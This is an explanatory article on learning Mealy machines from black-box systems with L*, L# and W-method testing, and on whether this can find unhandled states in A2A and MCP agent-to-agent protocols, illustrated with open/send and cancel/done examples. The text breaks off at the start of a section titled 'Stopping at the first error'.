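# Learning state machines from black-box AI agents: can they expose unhandled states in agent-to-agent communication?

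## State machines, black boxes and the protocols that connect AI agents

A finite state machine models a system that is always in one of a finite number of conditions, called states, and changes state only when an input arrives. The usual example is a turnstile, which stays locked until somebody pays and then stays unlocked until somebody walks through. Engineers also describe communication protocols as state machines, because the right reply to a message depends on what came before it. For example, a mail server should reject a request for messages before the user has logged in but accept the same request afterwards.

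Active automata learning is a family of methods for inferring a system's state machine from the outside. A program called the learner sends the system chosen sequences of inputs, records the replies and builds a state machine that reproduces them. *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* (Kruger, Junges and Rot, 2026) lists network protocols, smart cards, legacy software, the text editor Neovim and the version-control program Git among the systems that researchers have learned in this way. AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses the next step, are a newer candidate. Since 2025 they have had protocols for handing work to one another. Can a state machine learned this way expose the points in such an exchange where a message can arrive and the receiving agent has no proper response to it?

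### The Mealy machine

The kind of state machine that suits a protocol is the Mealy machine, which gives an output for every input. (Many textbook automata give only a yes or a no, once the whole input is in.) George Mealy described it in 1955 in *A Method for Synthesizing Sequential Circuits*, a paper on the design of switching circuits. In the notation of Kruger and colleagues it is a tuple

$$\mathcal{M} = (Q, q_0, I, O, \delta, \lambda)$$

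where $Q$ is a finite set of states, $q_0$ is the initial state, $I$ is a finite set of inputs and $O$ a finite set of outputs. The transition function $\delta : Q \times I \to Q$ gives the next state. The output function $\lambda : Q \times I \to O$ gives the reply.

Both functions depend only on the current state and the current input. Past inputs therefore affect the output only by changing the state, and the same input in the same state always produces the same output. Researchers also usually assume that the machine is complete, meaning that both functions are defined for every pair of state and input, even when the input makes no sense in that state.

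For example, a small messaging service might accept two inputs, "open" to start a session and "send" to deliver a message within it. It can output "ok", "ack" (short for acknowledged) or "error", and it starts in state 0.

| State | open | send |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ok, go to 1 | error, stay in 0 |
| 1 | error, go to 2 | ack, stay in 1 |
| 2 | error, stay in 2 | ack, go to 0 |

In the notation above, $\delta(1, \text{open}) = 2$ and $\lambda(1, \text{open}) = \text{error}$. To run a whole sequence, one takes the first input, notes the output, moves to the next state and carries on from there:

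$$\lambda(q, i\,\sigma) = \lambda(q, i)\;\lambda(\delta(q, i), \sigma)$$

where $i$ is the first input and $\sigma$ is the rest.

States 0 (no session) and 1 (session in progress) look like normal design, but state 2 is a fault. Suppose a client sends open, open, send, send and receives ok, error, ack, error. The second "open" puts the machine in state 2 and returns an error, which seems harmless because a session already exists. The first "send" then gets its ack but also closes the session, returning the machine to state 0. No reply shows that the session has closed until the second "send" fails. A programmer could easily cause this fault by writing code that sets a clean-up flag on a repeated "open" and checks the flag only after replying to a "send".

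*From Automata Learning to Model Checking* (Marksteiner, Sjödin and Sirjani, 2025) uses an introductory example similar to the open/send machine, a file service whose inputs are presenting credentials and reading. Presenting credentials logs the user in, and presenting them a second time logs the user out. This machine needs only two states, and the logout shows at the next read. In the open/send machine, one "send" succeeds before the fault shows, which makes the fault much easier to miss.

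### When two states are the same state

Two states are equivalent if every possible input sequence produces the same outputs from both. A sequence that produces different outputs proves the states different and is called a distinguishing sequence. The single input "open" distinguishes states 0 and 1, because it gives ok in state 0 and error in state 1. No single input distinguishes states 1 and 2, because "open" gives error in both and "send" gives ack in both. The sequence "send, send" does distinguish them, giving ack, ack from state 1 and ack, error from state 2. A sequence that starts with "open" cannot, because "open" takes both states to state 2 and all later outputs are identical.

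No two of the three states are equivalent, so the machine is minimal, meaning that no machine with fewer states behaves the same way. Dengler, Apel and Hermanns (2025), in *Automata Learning*, give the standard result that the minimal Mealy machine for a given behaviour is unique, apart from the names of its states. A learner therefore has a single target. A server may keep hundreds of variables in memory, but the minimal machine has no separate states for variables that never affect a later reply. Each state in a learned machine stands for a set of histories after which the system responds in the same way to any further inputs.

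Whether two states count as different depends on what the observer records. Dengler and colleagues study machines whose transitions take a random amount of time. In these machines, two states can give identical replies but differ in how long the replies take. If delays count as part of the behaviour, the smallest machine that matches it can need more states than one that matches only the replies. For an agent that answers in prose, the choice is much wider, since the observer could record the full text, its rough meaning, or only whether an answer came.

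### Black boxes

A black box is a system that one can examine only by giving it inputs and watching its outputs. Active automata learning treats the target, the system whose behaviour the learner tries to infer, as a black box even when someone has its source code.

A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare illustrates the difficulty using a box with two buttons and a light. After an hour of experiments, button 1 has always turned the light on and button 0 has always turned it off. A two-state machine fits these observations, but so does a larger machine that departs from the pattern only after four presses of button 1 in a row. Without an upper bound on the number of states, nobody can be sure of having seen everything the box does. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Automata, experiments with* states more generally that no algorithm can identify every Mealy machine when the number of states is unknown,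 although experiments are enough to identify a large part of them.

If the target is known to have at most $K$ states and the tester can reset it to its initial state, trying every sequence of $K$ inputs will visit every state. But the tester can visit a state without recognising it, as the open/send machine shows. The eight sequences of three inputs reach all three of its states, but they produce the same outputs on the two-state machine that the designer presumably wanted, in which a repeated "open" gets an error and changes nothing. Revealing the difference takes at least four inputs, and only two of the sixteen sequences of that length do so: open, open, send, followed by either input. A tester who ran only a few plausible conversations would almost certainly pass this service as correct.

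Agents that belong to different owners are black boxes to each other because companies do not share their internals. This is also true of older software, such as the industrial systems that Marksteiner and colleagues start from, whose protocol software is proprietary and can be examined only through its messages. With agents, the separation is part of the design. The A2A specification, which governs communication between agents, describes the parties as "independent, potentially opaque AI agent systems". *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026), explains that a client gets a public description of the other agent, an identifier for the piece of work, and the statuses that the work passes through, but not the agent's tools, memory, model or plan. Even an agent's owner may not see all of its internals, since many agents run on a model that another company hosts.

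### Language-model agents

A language model is a neural network that continues text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes the context, which is all the text it currently has as input, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the network again, until the reply is complete. This random draw is called sampling, and because of it, two runs from the same context can give different replies. Developers can have the program always take the most probable token instead, but many deployed systems use sampling.

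The network's weights normally stay fixed during use. Whatever carries over from one message to the next is therefore text that is still in the context or that other software has stored and copies back in.

An agent is a model of this kind inside a program that lets it act. *A Survey of Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Ehtesham, Singh and colleagues, 2025) broadly defines an AI agent as an autonomous software entity that perceives its environment through inputs and acts on it through outputs to reach goals. Function calling, which OpenAI introduced in 2023, is one common way for a model to act. The developer supplies a list of functions, each with a name, a description and a format for its arguments. To call a function, the model writes structured text that names it and fills in its arguments. The surrounding program then runs the function and returns the result.

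### A2A and MCP

A2A (Agent2Agent) is a protocol for handing work from one agent to another. Google launched it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. Version 1.0, the first stable specification, followed in March 2026. An agent publishes an agent card, a structured file that lists its abilities, its address and how to log in. Another agent's software reads the card and sends a message. The receiving side either replies directly or opens a task, a unit of delegated work with an identifier and a published status. Whatever the task produces is called an artifact. The specification defines the possible statuses and which requests return an error in each. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), more than 150 organisations back the protocol, and Huawei uses it to connect its phone assistant, Celia, with the agents inside individual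 apps.

The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, connects an AI application to tools and data. Anthropic launched it in November 2024. *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* explains that every new data source had needed its own custom connection. With MCP, a developer puts a database or a search service behind a server, and the AI application connects as a client to call its tools. In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) project released a version of the specification with no opening handshake and no sessions, so each request stands on its own. A server that needs to keep track of something across calls can return a handle, in effect a reference number, which stays in the model's context and links one call to the next when the model passes it back as an argument.

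### Two layers behind one address

The A2A project compares the two protocols using the example of a car repair shop. A mechanic agent reads fault codes from a diagnostic scanner through MCP, then asks a parts supplier's agent through A2A whether a certain part is in stock. The comparison also describes tools as generally predictable and agents as less so. This difference matters a great deal for anyone learning a state machine of the supplier, because two very different things are behind the supplier's address.

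One is the protocol software. It parses the incoming message, looks up the task, stores the new status and returns an error where the specification requires one. This is ordinary code, and like any mail server, it could contain a fault like the one in the open/send machine. The other is the model, which receives the text of the message and produces the text of the reply. Suppose the mechanic agent cancels an order that the supplier never confirmed. The message is well formed and the task exists, so nothing requires the protocol software to return an error. The model and the contents of its context determine whether the reply says "there is no such order" or confirms the cancellation.

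The Python server in Ghumare's guide, simplified from an official sample, shows how loosely the layers can be connected. A library component receives requests and stores tasks. The developer's own code sets the status to working, passes the message text to the agent, attaches the agent's reply as an artifact without examining it, and sets the status to completed. If the agent returns a question when the client needed an answer, the code still marks the task as completed. Developers of a serious deployment can add a check, but they have to anticipate the problem.

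An outside learner receives the output of both layers in a single reply. If it records only the status, the unanswered request looks like a successful run. If it also records the text, sampling can change the wording between runs, and a table with one output per cell can no longer describe the agent's behavior.

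## What counts as an unhandled state

An unhandled state is a situation where a message can arrive but nobody has provided a proper response to it. Part of this idea has had an exact definition since about 1980, when researchers at IBM's Zurich laboratory were checking telecommunications standards for design errors. Such errors are hard to avoid because there are usually "more interactions possible than anticipated" (*Protocol Validation by Duologue-Matrix Analysis*, 1978).

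### Two machines and two queues

A Mealy machine describes a single system. *On Communicating Finite-State Machines* (Brand and Zafiropulo, 1983) describes a conversation by giving each party its own finite state machine and joining each pair of parties by two queues, one in each direction. At each step, a machine either sends a message, which joins the back of a queue, or receives the message at the front of one. Messages keep their order and none are lost, but they can take any amount of time to arrive.

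The function $\text{succ}(s, -x)$ gives the state a machine enters when it sends message $x$ in state $s$, and $\text{succ}(s, +x)$ gives the state it enters when it receives $x$. Unlike the transition function of a complete Mealy machine, $\text{succ}$ is partial, so it may have no value for a message the designer did not expect in that state.

A global state consists of the current state of every machine and the contents of every queue. A reception is a pair $(s, x)$ of a state and a message. It is specified if $\text{succ}(s, +x)$ has a value. It is executable if the system can reach a global state in which some machine is in $s$ and $x$ is at the front of a queue leading to that machine. With $D$ for the set of specified receptions and $E$ for the set of executable ones, two kinds of fault follow:

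$$\text{unspecified receptions} = E \setminus D \qquad\qquad \text{unreachable receptions} = D \setminus E$$

Brand and Zafiropulo call a protocol well formed if both sets are empty. An unspecified reception is the closest formal counterpart of an unhandled state. Zafiropulo, West and colleagues (1980) explain in *Towards Analyzing and Synthesizing Protocols* that it puts the machine in an unknown state and makes its later behaviour unpredictable. They compare unreachable transitions to dead code. Such transitions are harmless if the designer added them to recover from malfunctions, but they reveal a mistake if the designer expected them to occur in normal use.

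A deadlock is a global state in which all queues are empty and every machine is waiting to receive a message. Zafiropulo and colleagues treat it as only a potential error because a designer may want a protocol to stop in this state once its work is complete.

### A cancellation that crosses a completion notice

Consider a client that hands a job to a worker and may change its mind.

| Machine | State | Possible steps |
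|---|---|---|
| Client | Idle | send *request*, go to Waiting |
| Client | Waiting | receive *done*, go to Idle; or send *cancel*, go to Cancelling |
| Client | Cancelling | receive *cancelled*, go to Idle |
| Worker | Free | receive *request*, go to Working |
| Worker | Working | send *done*, go to Free; or receive *cancel*, go to Stopping |
| Worker | Stopping | send *cancelled*, go to Free |

Each machine looks correct on its own. The client either waits for a result or cancels and waits for confirmation. The worker either finishes the job or stops and confirms the cancellation.

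Suppose the worker finishes and sends *done*, and the client sends *cancel* before *done* arrives. The client is then in Cancelling with *done* at the front of its queue, and the worker is in Free with *cancel* at the front of its queue. Neither machine has a step for the message at the front of its queue, so this global state has two unspecified receptions. The pair has nine reachable global states, and in the other eight, any message at the front of a queue has a matching step.

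Repairing this by having each machine discard the unexpected message and stay in its current state makes things worse in a way, because the client then waits for a *cancelled* that the worker will never send, and the worker waits for a request that the client will never send. Brand and Zafiropulo found the same pattern in an example where a user's request crosses a server's alarm. After they added the two missing receptions, the protocol was well formed but could still deadlock.

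In a better repair, the client accepts *done* while cancelling and returns to Idle, and the worker discards a late *cancel*. This works because the queues keep messages in order, so the late *cancel* always reaches the worker before the next request. If messages could overtake each other, the *cancel* might arrive after that request and stop the wrong job, unless each message carried a job identifier. The repair does not settle whether the client has to pay for a job it tried to cancel.

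More recent definitions differ in detail. *Safe Composition of CFSM Systems via Partial Gateways* (Barbanera, 2026) counts an unspecified reception only if a waiting machine cannot take a message from any of the queues it could read. The client and worker above still qualify. An agent with two partners would not yet qualify if it faced an unexpected message from one and an acceptable message from the other, because it could take the acceptable message and perhaps the unexpected one later. The paper also defines an orphan message as one that remains in a queue after every machine has reached a final state. A *cancel* sent to a worker that has shut down for good can become an orphan message.

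### Why no general test exists

Zafiropulo and colleagues automated the search through global states. Their program starts from the initial global state, applies every possible single step, and repeats this with each new global state until no more appear. They report that this line of work found several unspecified receptions in the 1976 version of X.21, a standard for connecting terminals to circuit-switched networks.

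The search is certain to end only if the number of global states is finite. A machine that can keep sending the same message without waiting for a reply can make a queue grow without limit, which makes the number of states infinite. An agent that streams progress updates does roughly this.

Brand and Zafiropulo proved that, with unlimited queues, no algorithm can decide for every protocol whether a given reception is executable. It follows that no algorithm can decide in general whether a protocol is well formed or can deadlock. Their proof uses the messages in the queues to represent the tape of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, so the communicating machines can simulate any program. A general test for unspecified receptions could then be used to decide whether any given program halts, which no algorithm can do. *Unreliability in Practical Subclasses of Communicating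 Systems* (2025) notes that two machines and two one-way queues are enough to simulate a Turing machine.

The result applies to the class of protocols, but many individual protocols are easy to check. If every queue has a fixed limit, the search ends. For two machines, the problem is solvable even when one of the two queues is unlimited. With three or more machines, one unlimited queue makes it unsolvable in general, because the extra machine can relay information around that queue. *Bounded Reachability Problems are Decidable in FIFO Machines* (Bollig, Finkel and Suresh, 2021) widened the solvable cases by restricting the order in which messages may enter each queue instead of their number.

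Even when deadlock detection is solvable, it can take a lot of computation. *Exposure to Deadlock for Communicating Processes is Hard to Detect* (1983) shows that the problem is PSPACE-hard even with limited, ordered queues, so no known algorithm stays fast as protocols grow. In practice, a tester can pick a limit $h$ and search only the global states whose queues stay below it. If the search finds no problems, there could still be some when more messages are in transit.

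### Three meanings of "unhandled"

"Unhandled" can describe a problem in a program, a specification or a pair of agents, and a problem in one need not be a problem in the others.

A program has a missing handler if it has no code for a certain message in a certain state. Anyone with the source code could in principle find the omission. But many programs have a catch-all that returns an error for everything the developer did not list. Some code then handles nearly every message, so one has to judge whether the catch-all's response is proper.

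A specification has a gap if it doesn't define a response to a case that can occur. Developers then have to choose one, and even careful developers can choose differently. Suppose the specification for the client and worker had no rule for a *cancel* that arrives after *done*. One developer's worker might discard the message, another's might return an error, and a third's might undo the job and send *cancelled*. All three would comply with the specification, but a client written for one could fail with another.

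Two correct agents can also reach a joint state (the combination of their own states and the messages in transit) that nobody foresaw. Filling the gaps on each side does not rule this out, as the deadlock in Brand and Zafiropulo's repaired example shows. Agents can also reach an unforeseen joint state without getting stuck. *Ensuring consistency on the joint beliefs of interacting agents*, by Paurobally, Cunningham and Jennings, describes negotiations in which some agents believe the group has reached an agreement, while others believe it has rejected the deal or is still bargaining. Lost or delayed messages can cause this. Zafiropulo and colleagues formally define a related notion, state ambiguity, which exists when one machine's state can coexist with several states of the other while all queues are empty. They treat it as a warning sign because the designer may have intended only one of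 those combinations.

A learner that questions only the worker can test the worker's half of the crossing without a race, by sending *request*, waiting for *done* and then sending *cancel*. The worker receives the same messages in the same order as in a real crossing. However, its replies don't show whether any client would send that *cancel*, or what the client would do next, so finding a bad joint state requires a model of both parties.

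### A learned machine has no gaps

An unspecified reception occurs when a message can reach a communicating machine in a state that has no transition for receiving it. Brand and Zafiropulo could therefore look for such faults without knowing what a protocol was for. They considered this a major advantage because writing down a protocol's intended function is difficult and error-prone.

A learned Mealy machine does not offer this advantage because it has an output for every input in every state. The learner records a result for each message it sends, even if the result is only that no reply came within the time limit. The open/send machine also had a complete table, even though its session closed without warning after a repeated "open". An unhandled state therefore appears in a learned machine as an ordinary output, and the same output can also be correct behaviour. A late *cancel* sent to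 a worker is an example.

| Recorded output | How it could be a fault | How it could be correct |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | The code has no branch for the message, or the worker has frozen | The protocol requires workers to discard late cancellations |
| Connection closed | The program has crashed | The protocol requires a worker to disconnect after an invalid message |
| Generic error | A catch-all has hidden a case that nobody considered | The protocol requires this error |
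| *cancelled* | The worker has confirmed the cancellation but kept the completed job | The worker can undo completed jobs and has done so |

Generic errors were already a problem in X.25, a standard for packet-switched networks. Zafiropulo and colleagues describe how the network's message clearing a call could cross a terminal's request for a new call. The specification permitted this collision but also required the network to report it as a "local procedure error", the label used for real protocol violations. From that label alone, neither an operator nor a learner could tell whether the terminal had broken the rules or two valid messages had crossed.

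Wrongly accepted messages are probably the easiest to overlook, because the reply looks like success. If a supplier's agent confirms the cancellation of an order that never existed, the learned machine contains a transition and output that look normal.

### Three yardsticks

A tester needs a standard to compare these outputs with before calling any of them a fault. Researchers who learned the state machines of network protocols have used three such standards.

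The specification is the most direct standard for comparison. If it requires an error in reply to a late *cancel* and the learned machine shows *cancelled*, the implementation is wrong. This comparison cannot settle cases that the specification leaves open, which likely include many unhandled states.

A tester can instead state a property that should hold in every run, such as "once the worker has sent *done*, no later message changes the result of that job". A program can then search the learned machine for a sequence that violates it. This works even where the specification has a gap, but the tester has to think of the property in advance. A property about results would not expose a worker that freezes after a late *cancel*, since the job's result stays the same.

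The remaining option is to compare two implementations of the same protocol. The tester learns a state machine for each and looks for an input sequence that produces different outputs. This needs neither a complete specification nor a list of properties, and it is well suited to finding gaps that two developers have filled differently. A difference needs further investigation because it does not show which implementation is at fault, and both may comply with the specification. The comparison also misses any fault that both implementations share.

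### FIPA's "not-understood"

Earlier agent languages included a standard reply to unexpected messages. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an association of companies and universities, published a language in which every message carries a label for what it does, such as "request", "agree", "refuse" or "inform". Its *Communicative Act Library Specification* (FIPA, 2002) includes the label "not-understood" for an agent that cannot process a message or was expecting a different one. The agent's reply repeats the message, gives a reason, and indicates that the agent has not acted on it. "Not-understood" is the only label in the library that every compliant agent must implement.

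An agent may send "not-understood" at any point in a conversation. In Brand and Zafiropulo's terms, this gives every state a default transition for messages the designer did not list. If an agent used the label consistently, a learner could tell which messages the agent did not expect, and silence in response to one would clearly be a fault.

FIPA's *Request Interaction Protocol Specification* (2002) warns that the default "not-understood" reply may end the whole interaction and void any commitments made during it. This is drastic if the message was valid and merely crossed another. Zafiropulo and colleagues had already objected to using recovery procedures for design errors. They pointed out that if an unspecified reception occurs in every attempt to set up a connection, recovery will follow each time and the connection will never be set up.

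An agent also has to detect a problem before it can send "not-understood". FIPA's examples use formal languages, so a program can check whether a message parses and whether its label fits the current step. A language model can produce a fluent reply to almost any text, so an unexpected message may not trigger anything like "not-understood" unless the developer has added a check or the model's reply points out the problem.

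Even an agent that checks every label can go wrong in FIPA's request protocol. The agent doing the work reports success with an "inform-done" message. The other agent may cancel at any point, using the same conversation identifier. The confirmation of a cancellation is also an "inform-done". If the cancellation and the report of success cross in transit, the cancelling agent may mistake the report for confirmation that the work has stopped, when the work is complete, unless it also checks the content or which message the reply refers to. FIPA lists asynchrony and the effects of cancelling among the issues "explicitly not addressed here".

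## How L* infers a Mealy machine and when the result can be trusted

To find out how a worker treats a late *cancel* or any other message, a tester first needs the worker's state machine. Many programs that infer state machines build on an algorithm called L* (read "L star"). *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) introduced L* for automata whose only output is yes or no. *Inferring Mealy Machines* (Shahbaz and Groz, 2009) is among the later papers that adapted it to Mealy machines.

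Angluin models learning as an exchange between a learner and a teacher who has the target machine. The learner sees only the teacher's answers to two kinds of query. In an output query, the learner picks a sequence of inputs, and the teacher runs it on the target from the initial state and returns the outputs. (For a yes/no automaton, this is called a membership query.) In an equivalence query, the learner presents its hypothesis, and the teacher either confirms that it behaves exactly like the target or returns a counterexample of the teacher's choice, however long.

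Output queries are easy to carry out on a network service because a program only has to reset the service, send the messages and record the replies. Equivalence queries are much harder, but L* is easiest to follow if we first assume that somebody can answer them.

### The observation table

L* keeps its results in an observation table. Each row belongs to a prefix, an input sequence that takes the target from its initial state to some state. Each column belongs to a suffix, an input sequence that the learner sends next to see how that state responds. The cell for prefix $s$ and suffix $e$ holds the outputs that the target gives to $e$ after it has processed $s$:

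$$T(s, e) = \lambda(\delta(q_0, s),\, e)$$

The upper part of the table starts with one prefix, the empty sequence. The lower part contains every sequence formed by adding one input to an upper prefix, except those already in the upper part. Upper rows become the states of the hypothesis, and lower rows show where its transitions lead. For a Mealy machine, the learner starts with one column per input, so each row contains the output of every transition from its state.

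If two rows differ in some column, that column's suffix is a distinguishing sequence, so the two prefixes lead to different states. If the rows are equal, the learner assumes the prefixes lead to the same state, but a suffix it has not tried might still distinguish them.

The learner can build a hypothesis once the table is closed and consistent. The table is closed if every lower row equals some upper row. Otherwise, a transition would lead to a state that the hypothesis does not have. The table is consistent if any two upper prefixes with equal rows still have equal rows after the learner adds the same input to both. Otherwise, one state would need two different next states for the same input.

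### Learning the open/send machine

The small messaging service with the inputs "open" and "send" has three states. A repeated "open" takes it to a faulty state in which the next "send" succeeds but silently closes the session. L* begins with this table:

| Part | Prefix | open | send |
|---|---|---|---|
| upper | (empty) | ok | error |
| lower | open | error | ack |
| lower | send | ok | error |

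The row for "open" matches no upper row, so the table is not closed. L* moves "open" to the upper part and adds its two extensions.

| Part | Prefix | open | send |
|---|---|---|---|
| upper | (empty) | ok | error |
| upper | open | error | ack |
| lower | send | ok | error |
| lower | open, open | error | ack |
| lower | open, send | error | ack |

Every lower row now equals an upper row. The table is also consistent, because no two upper rows are equal. The hypothesis has one state for each upper row:

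| State | open | send |
|---|---|---|
| A | ok, go to B | error, stay in A |
| B | error, stay in B | ack, stay in B |

This is presumably the service the designer wanted. The learner has already reached the faulty state through "open, open", but the row for that sequence is the same as the row for "open".

The learner now makes an equivalence query, and the teacher returns the counterexample open, open, send, send. The target outputs ok, error, ack, error, while the hypothesis outputs ok, error, ack, ack.

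Angluin's original method adds the counterexample and all its prefixes to the upper part. "Open" and "open, open" are then both upper prefixes with equal rows, but "open, send" and "open, open, send" have different rows. The table is therefore inconsistent, and L* repairs it by adding a suffix made of "send" followed by an input on which the last two rows differ, either "send, open" or "send, send".

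Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire later found a method that adds a single suffix instead of many rows. It replaces the beginning of the counterexample with the prefix that stands for the same state in the hypothesis, then checks whether the target's last output changes. Here the hypothesis is in state B after "open, open", and the prefix for B is "open". The learner sends "open, send, send", and the last output is ack instead of error, so "open, open" and "open" lead to different states, and the suffix "send, send" distinguishes them. In a longer counterexample, a binary search finds where to split it.

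With "send, send" as a new column, the row for "open, open" no longer matches any upper row. L* moves it up, adds its two extensions and fills in the cells:

| Part | Prefix | open | send | send, send |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| upper | (empty) | ok | error | error, error |
| upper | open | error | ack | ack, ack |
| upper | open, open | error | ack | ack, error |
| lower | send | ok | error | error, error |
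| lower | open, send | error | ack | ack, ack |
| lower | open, open, open | error | ack | ack, error |
| lower | open, open, send | ok | error | error, error |

The table is closed and consistent again, and the new hypothesis is identical to the open/send machine. The last row equals the first, so "send" in the faulty state returns the service to its initial state. The replies to eight input sequences, each at most five inputs long, are enough to fill the table's 21 cells.

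### Query counts and the L# algorithm

Each counterexample adds at least one state to the hypothesis, and the hypothesis never has more states than the target, so learning a target with $n$ states takes at most $n-1$ counterexamples. The number of output queries depends on how the learner processes each counterexample. Angluin's method can add a row for every input in a counterexample. With an alphabet of $|I|$ inputs and counterexamples at most $m$ inputs long, it needs on the order of $|I|\,n^2 m$ queries to learn a yes/no automaton.

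The factor $m$ matters when counterexamples are long. *LearnLib*, Frohme, Howar and Steffen's paper on their open-source library of learning algorithms, describes a monitor that watches a running system and reports any departure from the learned machine, possibly after days of operation. A counterexample of a million inputs could add a million rows to Angluin's table, while a binary search would need about 20 queries to find the one suffix the learner needs.

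Vaandrager, Garhewal and colleagues (2021), in *A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness*, replaced the table with a tree of all the replies so far. Their algorithm, L# ("L sharp"), looks for states that are apart, meaning that the learner has sent the same inputs from both and received different outputs. It keeps a basis of input sequences that lead to states it has proved different from one another, and a frontier of sequences that are one input longer. Wissmann (2026), in *Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning*, gives the algorithm as four rules, of which the learner always applies the first that fits:

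1. If a frontier sequence is apart from every basis sequence, it leads to a new state, and the learner moves it to the basis.
2. If the output at the end of a frontier sequence is still unknown, the learner sends that sequence.
3. If a frontier sequence could still match two basis sequences, the learner sends it again, followed by a suffix that separates those two. The reply rules out at least one of them.
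4. Otherwise, every frontier sequence matches exactly one basis sequence, and the learner builds a hypothesis and asks an equivalence query.

L* fills every cell of its table, even when the result isn't useful. L# sends a suffix only when the result will help distinguish states, and it needs on the order of $|I|\,n^2 + n \log m$ queries. The first term covers comparing about $|I|\,n$ frontier sequences with up to $n$ basis sequences, and the second covers the binary searches. (Papers on L# usually write $k$ for $|I|$, the number of inputs.) TTT, a 2014 algorithm that also avoids redundant tests, has the same bound.

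Wissmann also worked out the exact constants. L# needs at most

$$(|I|+1)\,n\,(n+1) + (n+1)\lceil \log_2 m \rceil + 1$$

queries, even if the teacher returns only the last output of each sequence. For a target with 10 states, 12 inputs and counterexamples of at most 20 inputs, this comes to 1,486. The total counts each equivalence query as one query, which is a large understatement for a real system.

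### What the proofs of 2026 guarantee

Wissmann proved this bound in Agda, a programming language that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step is valid. Suverkropp (2022), in *Towards a Formalization of L# in Coq*, had already formalized the algorithm's basic definitions in a similar system. For L* itself, Mascherbauer and Aichernig (2026), in *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean*, wrote a program that learns yes/no automata and proved properties of the code itself. Anthropic's Claude models wrote parts of the Agda and Lean proofs. Both systems check every step no matter who wrote it, so this does not make the proofs less reliable, but a person still has to check that the theorems express what they should.

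The Lean proof shows that if every counterexample is genuine, L* always stops and its result never has more states than the smallest correct automaton. If the teacher also accepts only correct hypotheses, the result is correct. So if the teacher accepts a wrong hypothesis, that hypothesis has too few states. The same reasoning works for Mealy machines, because each state in the hypothesis has a row that distinguishes it from the others.

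This error is a problem for anyone looking for unhandled states. The learned machine will not contain invented states, but it may lack the state with the fault, as the first hypothesis for the open/send machine did.

### Why a black box cannot answer an equivalence query

Angluin's teacher can answer an equivalence query because it already has the target machine. A tester with a black box can only send inputs and compare the outputs with those the hypothesis predicts. In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), Edward Moore showed that no finite experiment can prove that the hypothesis matches the black box, because a larger machine can pass every test and still differ from the hypothesis on a longer sequence.

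A limit on the number of states helps in principle, but the number of tests can still be enormous. Moore's example was a combination lock. A lock with keys 0 to 9 and a six-digit combination might output "open" on the last digit of the correct combination and "closed" on every other key press. After a wrong digit, it outputs "closed" until somebody resets it. It has only seven states, one for each number of correct digits from zero to five and one for failure. But there are a million combinations, and each attempt rules out only one. Until the learner finds the right one, every output is consistent with a one-state machine that always outputs "closed".

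Wissmann uses the same idea to prove that if the teacher rejects wrong hypotheses with a plain "no" instead of a counterexample, no algorithm can learn every yes/no automaton with a number of queries polynomial in the number of states. In the proof, the target accepts a single secret word, and the teacher keeps answering "no" until the learner has used up its queries. The modest query bounds of L* and L# therefore depend on a teacher that returns a counterexample whenever it rejects a hypothesis.

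Random testing is the simplest substitute for such a teacher. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1987) compares equivalence queries with learning from random samples, which aims for a hypothesis that is probably approximately correct. If a hypothesis is wrong on at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the sequences that the tester draws from, $N$ independent tests all miss the error with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, 299 tests bring this below 5%. Mascherbauer and Aichernig tested their program with 500 random words of length 10 per equivalence query, which was enough to learn a four-state automaton correctly.

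However, the guarantee covers only sequences like the ones in the sample. With the six-digit lock, 299 random combinations would miss the right one more than 99.9% of the time. The hypothesis would still be approximately correct, because it is wrong on only one combination in a million. Such a guarantee is of little use to a tester looking for rare faults, especially if an attacker can search for the same sequence.

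### The W-method

Conformance testing can give a firmer guarantee if the tester assumes a limit on the number of states. The W-method, which Tsun Chow published in 1978, builds each test from three parts. The first part takes the hypothesis to one of its states, and the second is a sequence of zero to $k+1$ inputs. The tests cover every state and every such sequence. The last part comes from a set $W$ of sequences that together distinguish every pair of states in the hypothesis, and it checks whether the target has reached the expected state.

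If the target passes all these tests and has at most $k$ more states than the hypothesis, the two are equivalent. The tester chooses $k$. A set of tests with this guarantee is called $k$-complete.

For the two-state hypothesis of the open/send machine, whether the tests expose the error depends on $k$. The empty sequence reaches state A, "open" reaches state B, and the single input "send" distinguishes them, so $W$ needs only that input. With $k=0$, the middle part of each test has at most one input. The method then produces five different tests, and the faulty service passes all of them. With $k=1$, it produces eleven different tests, and exactly one fails: open, open, send, send. The target has one more state than the hypothesis, so $k=1$ guarantees a failing test.

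If the hypothesis has $n$ states, the number of tests is at most

$$n \times \left(\sum_{i=0}^{k+1} |I|^i\right) \times |W|$$

For a hypothesis with 10 states, 12 inputs and three sequences in $W$, this gives:

| Extra states covered ($k$) | Tests, at most | Time at one second per test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,710 | 79 minutes |
| 2 | 56,550 | 16 hours |
| 3 | 678,630 | 8 days |

Each additional state multiplies the number of tests by about 12, the number of inputs. The actual number is often lower because some sequences are duplicates or prefixes of longer tests, but it grows at the same rate. Even $k=1$ can take three times as many tests as the learning phase of L#, which needs at most 1,486 queries. Kruger and colleagues note that conformance testing accounts for most of the interaction with the target.

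A successful run with $k=2$ shows that the target either matches the 10-state hypothesis or has at least 13 states. The tester has to judge which is true using information from outside the run, such as the size of the program or the number of phases in the specification.

The W-method also requires a hypothesis without redundant states, because no input sequence can distinguish two equivalent states. Some efficient versions of L* can produce intermediate hypotheses with redundant states. *Efficient Inference of Mealy Machines* (van Heerdt, 2014) showed that a small change to one of these versions avoids equivalence queries about such hypotheses, so that standard conformance tests work.

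Testers often combine methods. In an example by Frohme and colleagues, the W-method starts only when a user-written list of critical runs no longer produces a counterexample. Testers can also draw the middle part of each test at random, which gives up the guarantee but can reach faults deeper than $k+1$ inputs.

### Stopping at the first error

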